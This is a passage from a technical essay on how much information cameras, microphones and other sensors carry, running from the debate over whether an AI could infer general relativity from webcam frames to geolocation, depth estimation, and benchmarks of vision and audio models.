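Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that these limits may be far beyond human performance, though people assume they are close to it.

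The story doesn't show how much can be learned from a few observations, because its author decided what the scientists would discover. They also start with mathematics, a developed physics, and experience of living in a universe with laws. An AI that knew nothing except the webcam frames would have none of that, whereas one trained on physics textbooks would know general relativity before it received any frames.

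### titotal's reply

In 2023 titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, answered with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He takes Yudkowsky to mean that, after seeing the frames, the AI would assign a high probability to Newton's law of gravity and a fairly high one to general relativity. He grants that the AI could decode the image format and do the mathematics, and that the first few images would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. For example, if the apple turns slightly between two images, points near its centre move further than points near its edge, and details disappear on one side while others appear on the other. From this the AI could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object.

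His first objection is that later frames mostly repeat earlier ones. Once the AI is fairly sure that the apple falls with constant acceleration, frame 2,001 adds hardly anything to the first 2,000. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records almost nothing useful. But it takes at least four frames to test even constant acceleration, because any three positions fit a curve of constant acceleration.

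The effects that would reveal Newton's law are also far too small for a webcam. The law implies that two apples attract each other. For apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

$$F = \frac{Gm^2}{r^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of about $2.7\times10^{-11}$ m/s². If nothing else acted on them, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and they would collide after about 30 hours. titotal's figures are an acceleration of $2\times10^{-12}$ m/s², a movement of 0.1 nanometres and a collision after five days. His force is about right, but he seems not to have divided it by the apple's mass. His conclusion survives the correction easily. If one pixel covers a millimetre of the scene, 1.3 nanometres is roughly a millionth of a pixel. Three frames at thirty per second span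 only a fifteenth of a second, in which each apple would move towards the other by about a thousandth of the radius of a hydrogen atom.

Averaging can sometimes recover movements smaller than a pixel. If each frame fixed an apple's position to a hundredth of a pixel, the AI would need nearly 60 million measurements with independent errors to reach a precision of 1.3 nanometres. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because the AI can't isolate gravity from everything else that moves an apple. titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze at 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the attraction between the apples. The airflow around two neighbouring apples may also push them together, and averaging can't distinguish a steady push of this kind from gravity. To measure the attraction between objects in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure that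 kept out draughts. The AI can't isolate the effect of gravity on the bent grass either, because the grass's shape also depends on its stiffness, density and mass, none of which can be seen in the image.

Many rival laws would produce the same frames. The camera might be aboard a steadily accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires a body outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in it. It also requires a force that weakens with the square of the distance, but over a one-metre drop this weakening changes the apple's acceleration by only about three parts in ten million. The frames provide even less evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's, because near the Earth's surface the two differ by about one part in a billion, which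 over three frames comes to less than the radius of an atom. Astronomers found the difference in the orbit of Mercury and in the path of starlight passing the Sun.

titotal's last objection is a trick on the reader. The apple and the grass that illustrate his article are computer graphics, and neither program included Newton's gravity or Einstein's. An AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how the pictures came to exist.

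### Listing a theory and confirming it

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that titotal attacks a stronger claim than the essay makes. A mathematician can write down a theory without any evidence for it, and Yudkowsky expected Newton's theory to rank above Einstein's. Bayes' rule separates the two steps:

$$\frac{P(\text{Einstein}\mid\text{frames})}{P(\text{Newton}\mid\text{frames})} = \frac{P(\text{frames}\mid\text{Einstein})}{P(\text{frames}\mid\text{Newton})} \times \frac{P(\text{Einstein})}{P(\text{Newton})}$$

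Both theories predict almost the same frames, so the first factor on the right is very close to 1. The video therefore leaves the odds practically unchanged, and any case for general relativity has to come from the prior.

Yudkowsky's prior is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and assigns a starting weight of about $2^{-L}$ to an explanation that takes $L$ bits to write down. A program that stores the frames might need millions of bits. A program that describes a falling object and how a camera would picture it could be much shorter, so its starting weight would be enormously larger. A commenter on titotal's article says Yudkowsky estimated that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down. A few images contain millions of bits, which seems like more than enough to identify those laws.

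That comparison is too generous, because most of those bits describe the shading of the apple and few help to choose between laws. A short program that assumes constant acceleration reproduces the fall just as well as one that includes gravity. Another commenter points out that a full explanation must also specify the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more bits than the laws. The method might then select more complicated laws if they made the rest of the description simpler. A third thinks all of this could still fit into about a megabyte. Nobody in the exchange calculated the size, and no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly.

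The dispute then turns on which theory is simpler. Einstein's field equations are short once the mathematics of curved space is available:

$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}Rg_{\mu\nu} + \Lambda g_{\mu\nu} = \kappa T_{\mu\nu}$$

A defender of Yudkowsky argues that Newton's law seems simpler mainly because people find flat space obvious, and that a law can be short to state but take a lot of computation to simulate. Someone replying on titotal's side concedes that general relativity may be the simpler theory for a person who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. Three frames of video don't include that knowledge. If Einstein's theory took 50 more bits to state than Newton's, its starting odds relative to Newton's would be about one to a quadrillion, and the video wouldn't change them.

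One rejoinder uses the apple itself as evidence. Apples depend on chemistry, and a world with purely Newtonian laws probably couldn't contain them, so a reasoner that could work out which laws permit living things could learn about physics from the fact that apples exist. titotal answers that his pictures show a red clump and some green ones, neither of which needed any chemistry. The argument works only if the system can establish that the pictures come from a physical world and can calculate which kinds of physics produce fruit. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner has unlimited computing power, so it could do the calculation, but it would still need evidence that the pictures come from a physical world.

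Yudkowsky's own *Einstein's Arrogance* suggests that the gap between listing a hypothesis and confirming it is narrower for real thinkers. Picking out one correct hypothesis from 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. A test that passes only one wrong answer in a million supplies about 20 bits and still leaves around a hundred candidates. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must already have had a lot of evidence when he first thought of the right equations. By the same argument, a system with limited attention would need evidence before it singled out general relativity. An ideal reasoner that considers every theory wouldn't need that evidence, but the fact that it considered general relativity wouldn't show that it had learned anything from the webcam.

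The weak reading of the webcam claim may well be true, but we learn little about perception from it. The strong reading, in which three frames make general relativity likely, is false by titotal's calculations. In the comments on *That Alien Message*, one reader proposed giving a limited induction program three frames of a falling ball to see what it produced. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that could pass would be far too dangerous to test this way.

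In a more modest test in 2022, the organiser of a public contest published a binary file without explaining its format, and within two days human participants had worked out the exact rule that generated it. But the file stored its numbers in a standard computer format, which the participants recognised. It also recorded every step of a short program, whereas a camera records only a small part of the world.

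### Locating a photograph

Background knowledge can let a system infer a lot from an ordinary sensor reading, such as where a photograph was taken. Identifying one square kilometre of the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land takes about 27 bits of information. An uncompressed one-megapixel colour image has 24 million bits, so it may contain enough information to identify the location even if only a tiny fraction of those bits are relevant.

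In the online game GeoGuessr, players locate Street View images. Georgia Tech (2026) describes the method of Casapu, the reigning world champion. He starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country, and then uses vegetation, landscape and architecture to narrow down the region. A player can't use a pole to locate an image without knowing which countries use that type, much as an observer can't interpret the warehouse lamp without knowing its convention.

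For a benchmark called GeoRC, Casapu and two students each tried to identify where 500 images were taken, and researchers gave the same images to GPT-5, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The best model reached 90% accuracy, and the human team reached 96%. Georgia Tech reports that the models' explanations were vague or missing, while the human experts could clearly describe how they had deduced each location. The models' accuracy therefore doesn't show which clues they used.

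The models might also have seen some of the pictures in training, in which case a correct answer would show memory more than inference. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and guarded against this by including a private collection of unseen images alongside street scenes from around the world and places of interest in the United States.

Accuracy depends heavily on the photographs and on how close a guess has to be. Wizwand's *Geo-localization on Im2GPS 3k*, a page that collects results for one widely used photo set, lists these scores for GPT-5.2 and for GeoCLIP, a model built specifically to locate images:

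| Guess within | GPT-5.2 | GeoCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 32.6% | 27.7% |
| 25 km | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| 200 km | 48.8% | 48.6% |
| 750 km | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| 2,000 km | 76.7% | 80.7% |

These figures are second-hand, so small differences deserve little weight. GPT-5.2 found the approximate spot for about a third of the photographs and was more than 2,000 km off for nearly a quarter. Street View images nearly always show a road and its surroundings, but a private photograph may show a meal or a hotel wall, and knowledge about poles doesn't help if there isn't one in the picture.

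Background knowledge can also mislead. The investigative group Bellingcat tested models on a photograph of a beach hotel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), most older models recognised the country but missed the town. Many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside resort, because of the Ferris wheel. The wheel was relevant evidence, but it fitted more than one town, and the models appear to have chosen the one they associated with a Ferris wheel.

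Bellingcat also gave five of its hardest images to GPT-5 Pro, which cost users €200 a month, and it did no better than the smaller o4-mini-high. We would expect this result if the images contained too few clues, but five images are a small sample and both models date from 2025. No model's failure can prove that the clues were insufficient, because a newer model might still locate the images and show that there were enough.

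In another small test, reported by Simon Willison, OpenAI's o3 narrowly beat a strong GeoGuessr player over five rounds. The player also attached false GPS coordinates to some images. When he prompted o3 to read them, it flagged that they pointed to suburban Bangkok while the picture showed a coffee-growing region of the Andes. Removing or changing a photograph's location tag therefore doesn't hide where it was taken if the scene is enough to identify the place.

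### Signals that nobody meant to record

Other sensors also record more than their designers intended. Sound makes nearby objects vibrate, and researchers have recovered recognisable sound from silent video of such objects. The vibrations are usually much smaller than a pixel, but they slightly change the brightness of many pixels along edges, and software can combine these weak measurements. The attraction between titotal's apples is too small for this method to detect, and air currents would swamp it anyway.

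A camera recording 30 full frames per second captures only vibrations below 15 Hz, far below the range of speech. Recovering speech from video therefore requires a high-speed camera, or one that takes many samples per frame by exposing each row at a slightly different moment. The sound must also be loud enough to move a lightweight, well-lit object, and heavy video compression can erase the movement.

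Motion sensors in phones can pick up speech from the phone's own loudspeaker, because the sound shakes the case. An optical mouse tracks its movement by photographing the surface beneath it many times a second, so a sensitive one can pick up the desk's vibrations when someone talks. Both usually capture a noisy and incomplete version of the voice. Recovering the words then depends heavily on background knowledge, which lets a model trained on speech look for the words that best fit what remains. A model that fills the gaps with likely words may, however, produce a fluent sentence that nobody said. Recognising one of ten spoken digits takes only about 3.3 bits of information, while transcribing a free conversation takes far more, so success with digits is weak evidence that a model can transcribe conversation.

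Audio recordings can contain traces of when they were made. Mains electricity alternates at about 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the country, and many recordings pick up a faint hum from it. The exact frequency varies as supply and demand change, in nearly the same way across a connected grid. An investigator who has a log of that grid's frequency can date the recording by finding the stretch of the log that matches the hum. Picking one second out of a year takes about 25 bits, so the recording has to be long enough, and the hum clear enough, for its pattern to be unique. Without a log from the same grid, the investigator couldn't get a date from the hum.

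## What camera images determine and what they leave open

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat grid of numbers. Many different scenes can produce the same grid, so the image alone does not determine which of them was photographed.

### From light to pixels

A camera lens focuses the light from each direction onto one spot of an image sensor, where a pixel records the light it receives during the exposure as a number. That number depends on both how strongly a surface is lit and how much light it reflects, so a grey wall in sunlight and a white wall in shade can give the same number. *Perception as construction of the world* compares vision to being told that two numbers add up to 10 and having to name both. Color is also ambiguous, because an ordinary camera reduces the whole spectrum to three values, and two materials that reflect different wavelengths can look identical.

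The number of photons reaching a pixel varies by chance. If the pixel collects $N$ electrons on average, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{N}$. That is 1% of the signal at 10,000 electrons but 20% at 25, so dark parts of a picture are noisier relative to their signal. The electronics add a small error, perhaps 2 electrons.

A pixel can also fill up. If it holds at most 10,000 electrons and the electronics add an error of 2 electrons, its *dynamic range*, the ratio of the brightest to the faintest light it can usefully record, is about 5,000 to 1. The contrast between a dark tunnel wall and the sunlit road outside can exceed this range, so a single exposure will either overexpose the road or lose the wall in noise. The camera can merge a short and a long exposure, but anything that moves between the two will be in a different place in each.

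A long exposure collects more light but blurs movement. Suppose the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels (a measure of magnification explained below) and a cyclist 10 metres away crosses its view at 5 metres per second. The cyclist's image moves 500 pixels per second, so an exposure of a fiftieth of a second blurs it over 10 pixels. An exposure of a thousandth of a second reduces the blur to half a pixel but collects a twentieth of the light, which makes the noise about 4.5 times larger relative to the signal.

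Many cameras read their sensors row by row, so an upright post can appear to lean when the camera is moving. If a camera reads 1,000 rows in a fiftieth of a second, a post that fills 500 rows takes a hundredth of a second to record. If the camera is on a car passing the post at 15 metres per second from 5 metres away, the post's image moves 30 pixels in that time, and the post appears to lean by about 3 degrees. Software can correct this if it has data on the car's motion. Without that data, a single frame isn't enough to determine whether the post really leans.

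### Twice as large and twice as far

For a simple camera without lens distortion, a point at sideways distance $X$ and depth $Z$ appears at the horizontal pixel position

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $c$ is the position of the image centre. An object of width $W$ therefore spans $fW/Z$ pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 0.5 metres wide spans 5 pixels at a distance of 100 metres. So does a figure 1 metre wide at 200 metres. The second figure even has the same brightness, because each pixel covers four times as much of its surface and receives a quarter of the light from each patch. If everything in a scene doubles in size and distance, the picture stays the same, apart from effects such as haze and focus.

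The lens creates a different ambiguity. *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) uses the same equation to show that multiplying the focal length and all depths by the same factor does not move any point in the image. A zoom lens can make a distant street look like a near one. In this case, however, the alternative scene is stretched in depth but not in width, so with a factor of two its cars would be twice as long as usual. An observer who knows the shape of a car can use it to estimate the focal length.

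Knowing an object's size also helps a system estimate its distance. If the system knows that a figure 18 pixels high in the image is an adult 1.8 metres tall, it can calculate that the figure is 100 metres away. But if the figure is a child 1.2 metres tall, the distance is 67 metres.

Another method uses perspective. On flat ground, the base of an object at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ pixels below the horizon for a camera at height $h$. If the camera is 1.5 metres up, a person whose feet are 15 pixels below the horizon is 100 metres away. This method gives a distance in metres and doesn't require the person's height, but it's very sensitive to the camera's tilt. An error of half a degree in the tilt shifts the horizon by nearly 9 pixels, enough to change the estimate from 100 metres to 63 or 239.

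Moving the camera gives the system a second viewpoint. When the camera moves sideways, near objects shift more in the image than far ones, but these shifts give only relative distances unless the system knows how far the camera travelled. Footage of a model railway from a slow-moving camera can match footage of a real railway from a fast-moving one. The method also assumes that the objects stay still. If a car in the next lane travels at the same speed as the camera, it stays in the same place in the image, as a distant mountain would.

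### What a second camera adds

Two cameras side by side remove the need to know how far the camera moved, because engineers can measure the distance between them, the *baseline* $b$. A point at depth $Z$ appears at slightly different positions in the two images. The difference, called the *disparity*, is $d = fb/Z$, which gives $Z = fb/d$. A small matching error $\delta d$ therefore causes a depth error of about

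$$\delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fb}\,\delta d$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 metres, a quarter-pixel matching error has these effects:

| Distance | Disparity | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 12 pixels | 0.2 m |
| 50 m | 2.4 pixels | 5 m |
| 100 m | 1.2 pixels | 21 m |

The depth error grows with the square of the distance because distant objects have a smaller disparity, so the same matching error is a larger share of it. A baseline ten times as wide would cut the depth error at 50 metres to half a metre, but it would also make matching harder because the two cameras' views of each object would differ more.

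If one camera in a stereo pair has turned slightly in its mount, averaging over many frames doesn't remove the error, because it is the same in every frame. A rotation of a hundredth of a degree shifts that camera's image by about 0.17 pixels, which makes everything at 50 metres appear about 3.6 metres too near or too far. The software also has to find the same point in both images. It has nothing to match on a blank white wall, and on a railing with identical bars it finds several matches that fit equally well.

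### Hidden, transparent, reflecting, dark and overexposed

When one object hides another, no light travels directly from the hidden surface to the camera. Unless the picture contains an indirect trace, such as a shadow, it has no information about that surface. If part of the object is visible, a prior can still support a good guess about the hidden part. *Perception as construction of the world* gives the example of a disk with a square in front of it. People see a complete disk, although a disk with a piece cut out would look the same.

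A clean window is usually detectable in a camera image, though less easily than a wall. It reflects roughly 8% of the light that hits it straight on, so the image contains a faint reflection on top of the view through the pane. Frames, dirt and fingerprints are further clues. A better algorithm can use these traces if they are stronger than the noise. Against a bright background they may be too weak, and an image of the pane is then practically the same as an image of an open doorway.

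Light from a mirror reaches the camera as if it came from a room behind the glass. Inside the mirror's edges, a still picture can match one of a real room exactly, and measuring depth with two cameras will give the distance to that apparent room. The clues that it is a mirror are mostly elsewhere in the picture, such as a frame, reversed writing or objects that appear twice. A robot can also move and check whether a robot it sees approaching moves in step with it.

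A dark image can contain information about a pedestrian that is hard to extract. Suppose each pixel collects 5 electrons from a dark road and 6 from a pedestrian's coat, with a total noise of about 3. No single pixel is enough to detect the pedestrian. But a person 1.7 metres tall and 100 metres away covers about 85 pixels, and averaging over them reduces the noise to roughly a third of an electron, so the difference of one electron becomes detectable. Averaging doesn't help if the coat and the road send equal light to the camera, or if the camera has already rounded such small values to zero.

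Glare erases some detail in a camera image and obscures other detail. Once a pixel is full, any brighter light gives the same maximum value, so detail in front of a low sun is missing from that frame. Light scattered inside the lens also brightens pixels that aren't full. Those pixels still record the scene, but with less contrast and more noise, and software can recover some of the obscured detail.

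### How a model gets metres from one image

Neural networks can estimate the depth of every pixel from a single picture. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) separates models of *relative* depth, which give the order and proportions of distances up to an unknown scale, from models of *metric* depth, which give distances in metres. The pixels alone don't determine the scale, so a metric model has to infer it from its training, in effect from many examples of doors, cars and people with measured distances.

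This works only if the model accounts for the lens. *A Simple yet Effective Test-Time Adaptation for Zero-Shot Monocular Metric Depth Estimation* (2024) notes that most models are trained for one camera and give wrongly scaled depths with another. Metric3D, a widely used model, deals with this by converting every picture to a standard camera's focal length. Suppose that focal length is 1,000 pixels and the network places a person at 100 metres. If the real focal length was 2,000 pixels, the software doubles the distance to 200 metres. Someone has to supply the real focal length, and a 10% error in it makes every distance 10% wrong.

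Other models estimate the lens's properties from the picture. *Depth Pro* (2024) describes a network that infers the field of view from its own intermediate features, so it doesn't need the focal length as an input. This is convenient for photographs from the internet, but it replaces a measurement with another learned estimate. Wide-angle lenses remain difficult because they bend straight lines and don't follow the simple projection formula. Both *Depth Any Camera* (2025) and *UniDAC* (2026) report unsatisfactory results from earlier models of this kind on such images, and each presents a new model.

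Even with the right lens, a metric model relies on familiar objects having their usual sizes. Given a good picture of a doll's house, it will tend to estimate the distances of a real house. *DfD-GS* (2026) notes that absolute depth from one image still depends largely on learned priors, and adds a physical cue, the blur of out-of-focus objects. For a lens with known settings, this blur depends on true distance, so it differs between the doll's house and the real house. The cue weakens when the lens opening is small and everything beyond a few metres is sharp.

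General-purpose models can now also estimate depth from ordinary images to some extent. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, received such images and the camera's parameters in robot manipulation tasks. In the recorded examples, its depth estimates were off by a few centimetres on average. These results are weak evidence of how well it would estimate depth on a street, because manipulation takes place at short range and the model knew the camera's parameters. Some tasks remained difficult even when the model received the true depths.

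### How vision-language models compare with people

*Vision-language models* take images and text and answer in text. Researchers test them and people on the same images to see whether the models' mistakes are due to missing information. The results have changed quickly. On the 1,400 questions in *SpatiaLab* (2026), which cover depth, size, orientation and position in realistic scenes, models did considerably worse than people. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), the gap between people and the best model was widest, at 51 percentage points, on tasks that required taking another perspective.

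GPT-6 Astra has closed much of the gap between models and people in spatial reasoning. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) found it level with people on two-dimensional reasoning and close to them, at 89.6%, on reasoning in three dimensions and across several views. *FlowBench* (2026) tested reasoning about how objects are arranged after a movement. On real scenes, GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category, most clearly on questions with a metric threshold, such as how many objects are near another. People tended to answer as if nothing had moved. On simulated scenes, people still did better than the untrained models. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative.

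Other recent tests show large gaps on tasks that people find easy. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 16 models on objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks. The models saw each object from two opposite sides and had to count the blocks of each colour. An answer counted only if every number was right. Thirty volunteers each tried one object, and 28 succeeded. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has 17 tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting separate fields in an aerial view. Three people and six models answered 85 such questions.

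| Test | Model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpatiaLab*, open-ended questions | GPT-5-mini | 40.9% | 64.9% |
| *Show, Don't Tell*, overall | GPT-5.4 | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, repeated looking | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, blocks per colour | Best of 16 | 7.2% | 93.3% |
| *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, two-dimensional reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 95.8% |
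| *FlowBench*, metric thresholds in real scenes | GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 71.3% |

GPT-6 Astra took neither the block test nor the repeated-looking test, so those gaps may have narrowed since.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without the image to see how much it could guess. It scored 2.4%, the same as when it had the image but answered without reasoning first. Raising its reasoning effort to the maximum improved its score only to 10.6% and cost nearly a hundred times as much per question. Across the models, the share of objects they failed to count grew as the scenes became more crowded. On three path-following tasks, the models usually went wrong within the first step or two. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% on its own and 50.6% when it could write and run image-processing code, which suggests that the images contained a lot of information that the model didn't extract by looking.

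A flat version of the block test narrows down the cause. When the same blocks appeared as separate tiles, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Most of its remaining mistakes came from confusing gold with yellow, and ignoring that difference raised its score to 89.8%. With the same allowance, it scored only 6.0% on the three-dimensional objects. So the model could count coloured blocks fairly well, but not when it had to combine two views of an object with parts hidden in each.

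Models are also weak at estimating distances in metres. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models several photographs of a scene with certain objects marked, and asked for each object's orientation and its position and size in metres. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 81.4% for relative layout and 58.7% for metric accuracy. All 18 models scored lower on metric accuracy than on relative layout in indoor, tabletop and outdoor scenes.

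Some of this shortfall may be unavoidable, because photographs taken an unknown distance apart don't determine the overall size of a scene. But Wu and colleagues corrected for overall scale before they judged positions and overlap, and a wrong scale could lose a model only a third of the metric score. A reconstruction twice the correct size but otherwise perfect would still get about 67%. GPT-6 Astra averaged less than that, so it must have made other errors.

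Wu and colleagues then supplied some of the missing geometry. True depths raised the metric score of GPT-5.6 Sol by 18.1 points on a set of indoor scenes. With the camera's position added, the average error in an object's location fell from 0.65 to 0.28 metres. Wu and colleagues also asked models to plan a path to a target in a room. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of cases from photographs alone, 35.5% with a map it had made itself, and 97.1% with a correct map. It could plan the route but had misjudged where things were. They report no human scores, so it's unclear how much better a person would do from the same photographs.

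*KilometerVision* (Mahendran, King and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-5, on walking tours of up to ten minutes. One type of question gives the camera's starting direction and asks for its final direction, which a viewer can work out by tracking every turn. The models relied almost entirely on recognising sights and matching text instead of tracking the route.

### Information that reaches the model but not the answer

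If a person can answer a question about a picture, that doesn't prove the model received the same information, because the input channel may have shrunk the image first. A vision-language model usually has a *vision encoder*, a network that converts the image into lists of numbers, and a language model that receives those lists and writes the answer. Researchers can train a probe on the encoder's output to see what information was available to the language model.

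*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with direct readouts of their own visual encoders on tasks such as judging depth and finding the same point in two pictures. The full models did much worse, often near chance. The visual information remained readable throughout the network, and retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was how the language model used the visual information it received.

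In the block test, a probe on the image data that enters the language model of Qwen3.5-27B recovered every colour count for 65.0% of objects, while the model answered 3.0% correctly. After training on 800 examples that left the encoder unchanged, the model reached 68.6%, but it still used the counts unreliably. When asked which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text.

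*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that smaller models that gave wrong counts still represented the correct ones internally. Strengthening the internal signal for the correct count improved the answers of the one model tested this way. That work used synthetic pictures of one to nine objects, so the results may not hold for photographs. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied three models on twelve benchmarks and found that the evidence for the right answer was readable in the middle layers but had little effect on the output until the last layers.

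A successful probe can still mislead. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, asked a small Qwen model where one object was relative to another, and then replaced the photograph with a blank grey image:

| Direction | Probe | Answer with photograph | Answer with grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% |

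The model clearly used the picture to judge left and right. For above and below, where the probe did best, the picture made no difference, and the model mostly answered "above". Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe had picked up a default from language rather than something the model saw. For in front and behind, the model did worse than chance, but only when it could see the photograph. It evidently responded to a real visual cue but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern across fourteen models, all with 27 billion parameters or fewer.

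This objection hardly applies to the block result. The blocks were arranged at random and their number wasn't given in the question, so no default could have produced complete colour counts for 65% of new objects. The probe must have got the counts from the image data.

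## What sound, range and position sensors add

A camera image often does not show how far away something is, how fast it is moving or what is behind it. Other sensors measure some of these directly, but each has its own ambiguities. How much a second sensor adds therefore depends largely on whether it fails in the same situations as the first.

### Where a sound comes from

A microphone records how air pressure changes over time. One microphone is often enough to recognise speech or a siren, but it leaves the direction of the sound almost entirely open. A system with two microphones can use the fact that sound reaches the nearer one first. For a distant source at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the delay is

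$$\tau = \frac{d\sin\theta}{c}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the microphones and $c$ is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With microphones 0.2 metres apart, the delay is never more than 0.58 milliseconds. At 48,000 samples per second, a delay of one sample corresponds to about 2 degrees for a source straight ahead. Far to one side, a single sample covers about 15 degrees, because the delay barely changes with direction there. Software can interpolate between samples, so it can do somewhat better than this with a clear sound.

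Two microphones cannot tell front from back from the delay alone, whatever the sampling rate. A siren ahead of them and 30 degrees to the right produces the same delay as one behind them and 30 degrees to the right. A robot can resolve the ambiguity by turning. If it turns 10 degrees to the right, the delay falls from 0.29 to 0.20 milliseconds for the siren in front and rises to 0.37 for the one behind. A third microphone outside the line of the first two also resolves it. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) places several microphones around the central sensor dome of its cars, and says the cars can often hear which way a siren is travelling before it comes into view.

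Echoes make it harder to tell which direction a siren is coming from. An echo that travels 3 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 9 milliseconds later, from the direction of the wall that reflected it. Software can handle many echoes by relying on the first sound to arrive. But if a building blocks the direct path, the first sound to arrive is itself an echo, and the siren seems to come from the wrong street.

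Distance is harder to judge from sound than direction. Sound power falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, so a quiet source nearby can sound like a loud one far away. Indoors, reverberation is about equally strong throughout a room while the direct sound weakens with distance, so the ratio between them helps indicate how far away the source is. Outdoors there is often too little echo for this. Two microphone pairs 2 metres apart can triangulate instead, but for a source 20 metres away, a 2-degree error in the angle between their measured directions shifts the estimated distance by about 7 metres.

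When two people talk at once, a single microphone records the sum of their voices, and many pairs of voices could produce the same sum. With two microphones, software can shift one recording until the first speaker's voice lines up in both, then subtract one recording from the other to remove that voice. This works only if the speakers are in different directions and, in general, there are no more speakers than microphones. Otherwise, a model has to use patterns learned from voices and language to determine which sounds belong together.

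### How well audio models hear

Large audio-language models take sound and text as input and answer in text. According to *SPUR* (2025), most of them accept only one audio channel, so they never receive the delays between microphones. *Any Channel Count, One Token Stream* (You, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if sounds in 71 stereo recordings came from the left or the right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the two channels mixed into one, was right 46.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The paper's own model, SpheraAudio, received both channels and was right 95.8% of the time. An older model, BAT, also received both channels but was right only 70.4% of the time, so having both channels was necessary for high accuracy but not enough.

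You and colleagues also compared the models on scenes in which SpheraAudio received four channels that together record direction in three dimensions:

| Question about the sound | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one channel | SpheraAudio, four channels |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal direction | 9.7% | 55.6% |
| Full coordinates | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| Distance | 55.8% | 74.8% |
| Number of sources | 54.3% | 60.7% |
| Whether the source is moving | 73.9% | 73.4% |

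A single channel evidently keeps much of the information about movement and some about distance, but hardly any about direction. Part of the remaining gap comes from training, since You and colleagues trained SpheraAudio for such questions. Training also matters among two-channel models. *OWL* (2025) describes a model trained on depth images and simulated echoes to learn how rooms shape sound. This training cut its average direction error by 11 degrees, and the model needs only audio when in use.

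Noise is a separate problem. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports the share of words that two speech recognisers got wrong when their developers added music and noise to clear English recordings:

| Noise power compared with speech | Parakeet | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| One tenth | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Equal | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| About three times | 12.2% | 19.4% |

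Both recognisers received equally noisy recordings, so at the highest noise level Canary missed words that could still be identified from the sound. *AHELM* (2025) found far larger differences on another test of speech in difficult conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3.9% of the words wrong, while three preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio got between 45% and 82% wrong. A system that transcribed the speech with OpenAI's dedicated recogniser and then passed the text to GPT-4o got 4.7% wrong. The recordings were therefore clear enough for nearly all the words to be identified, and the previews may have misrecognised them or failed to follow the instruction to transcribe them.

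A speech recogniser's prior knowledge of the language affects its accuracy as much as noise does. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested versions of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on Javanese. After training on clean Javanese speech, the smallest version had an error rate of 60% on clean recordings and 101% when noise and speech were equally strong. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.) Training on noisy speech lowered the error rate on the noisy recordings to 91% but raised it on the clean ones to 65%.

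A model may still answer when its input contains too little signal. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) added increasing noise to the inputs of two models. Their accuracy held until the noise was as strong as the signal, then fell sharply. When the noise was a hundred times as strong as the signal, some of their written reasoning described sounds that weren't in the recording.

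### Lidar

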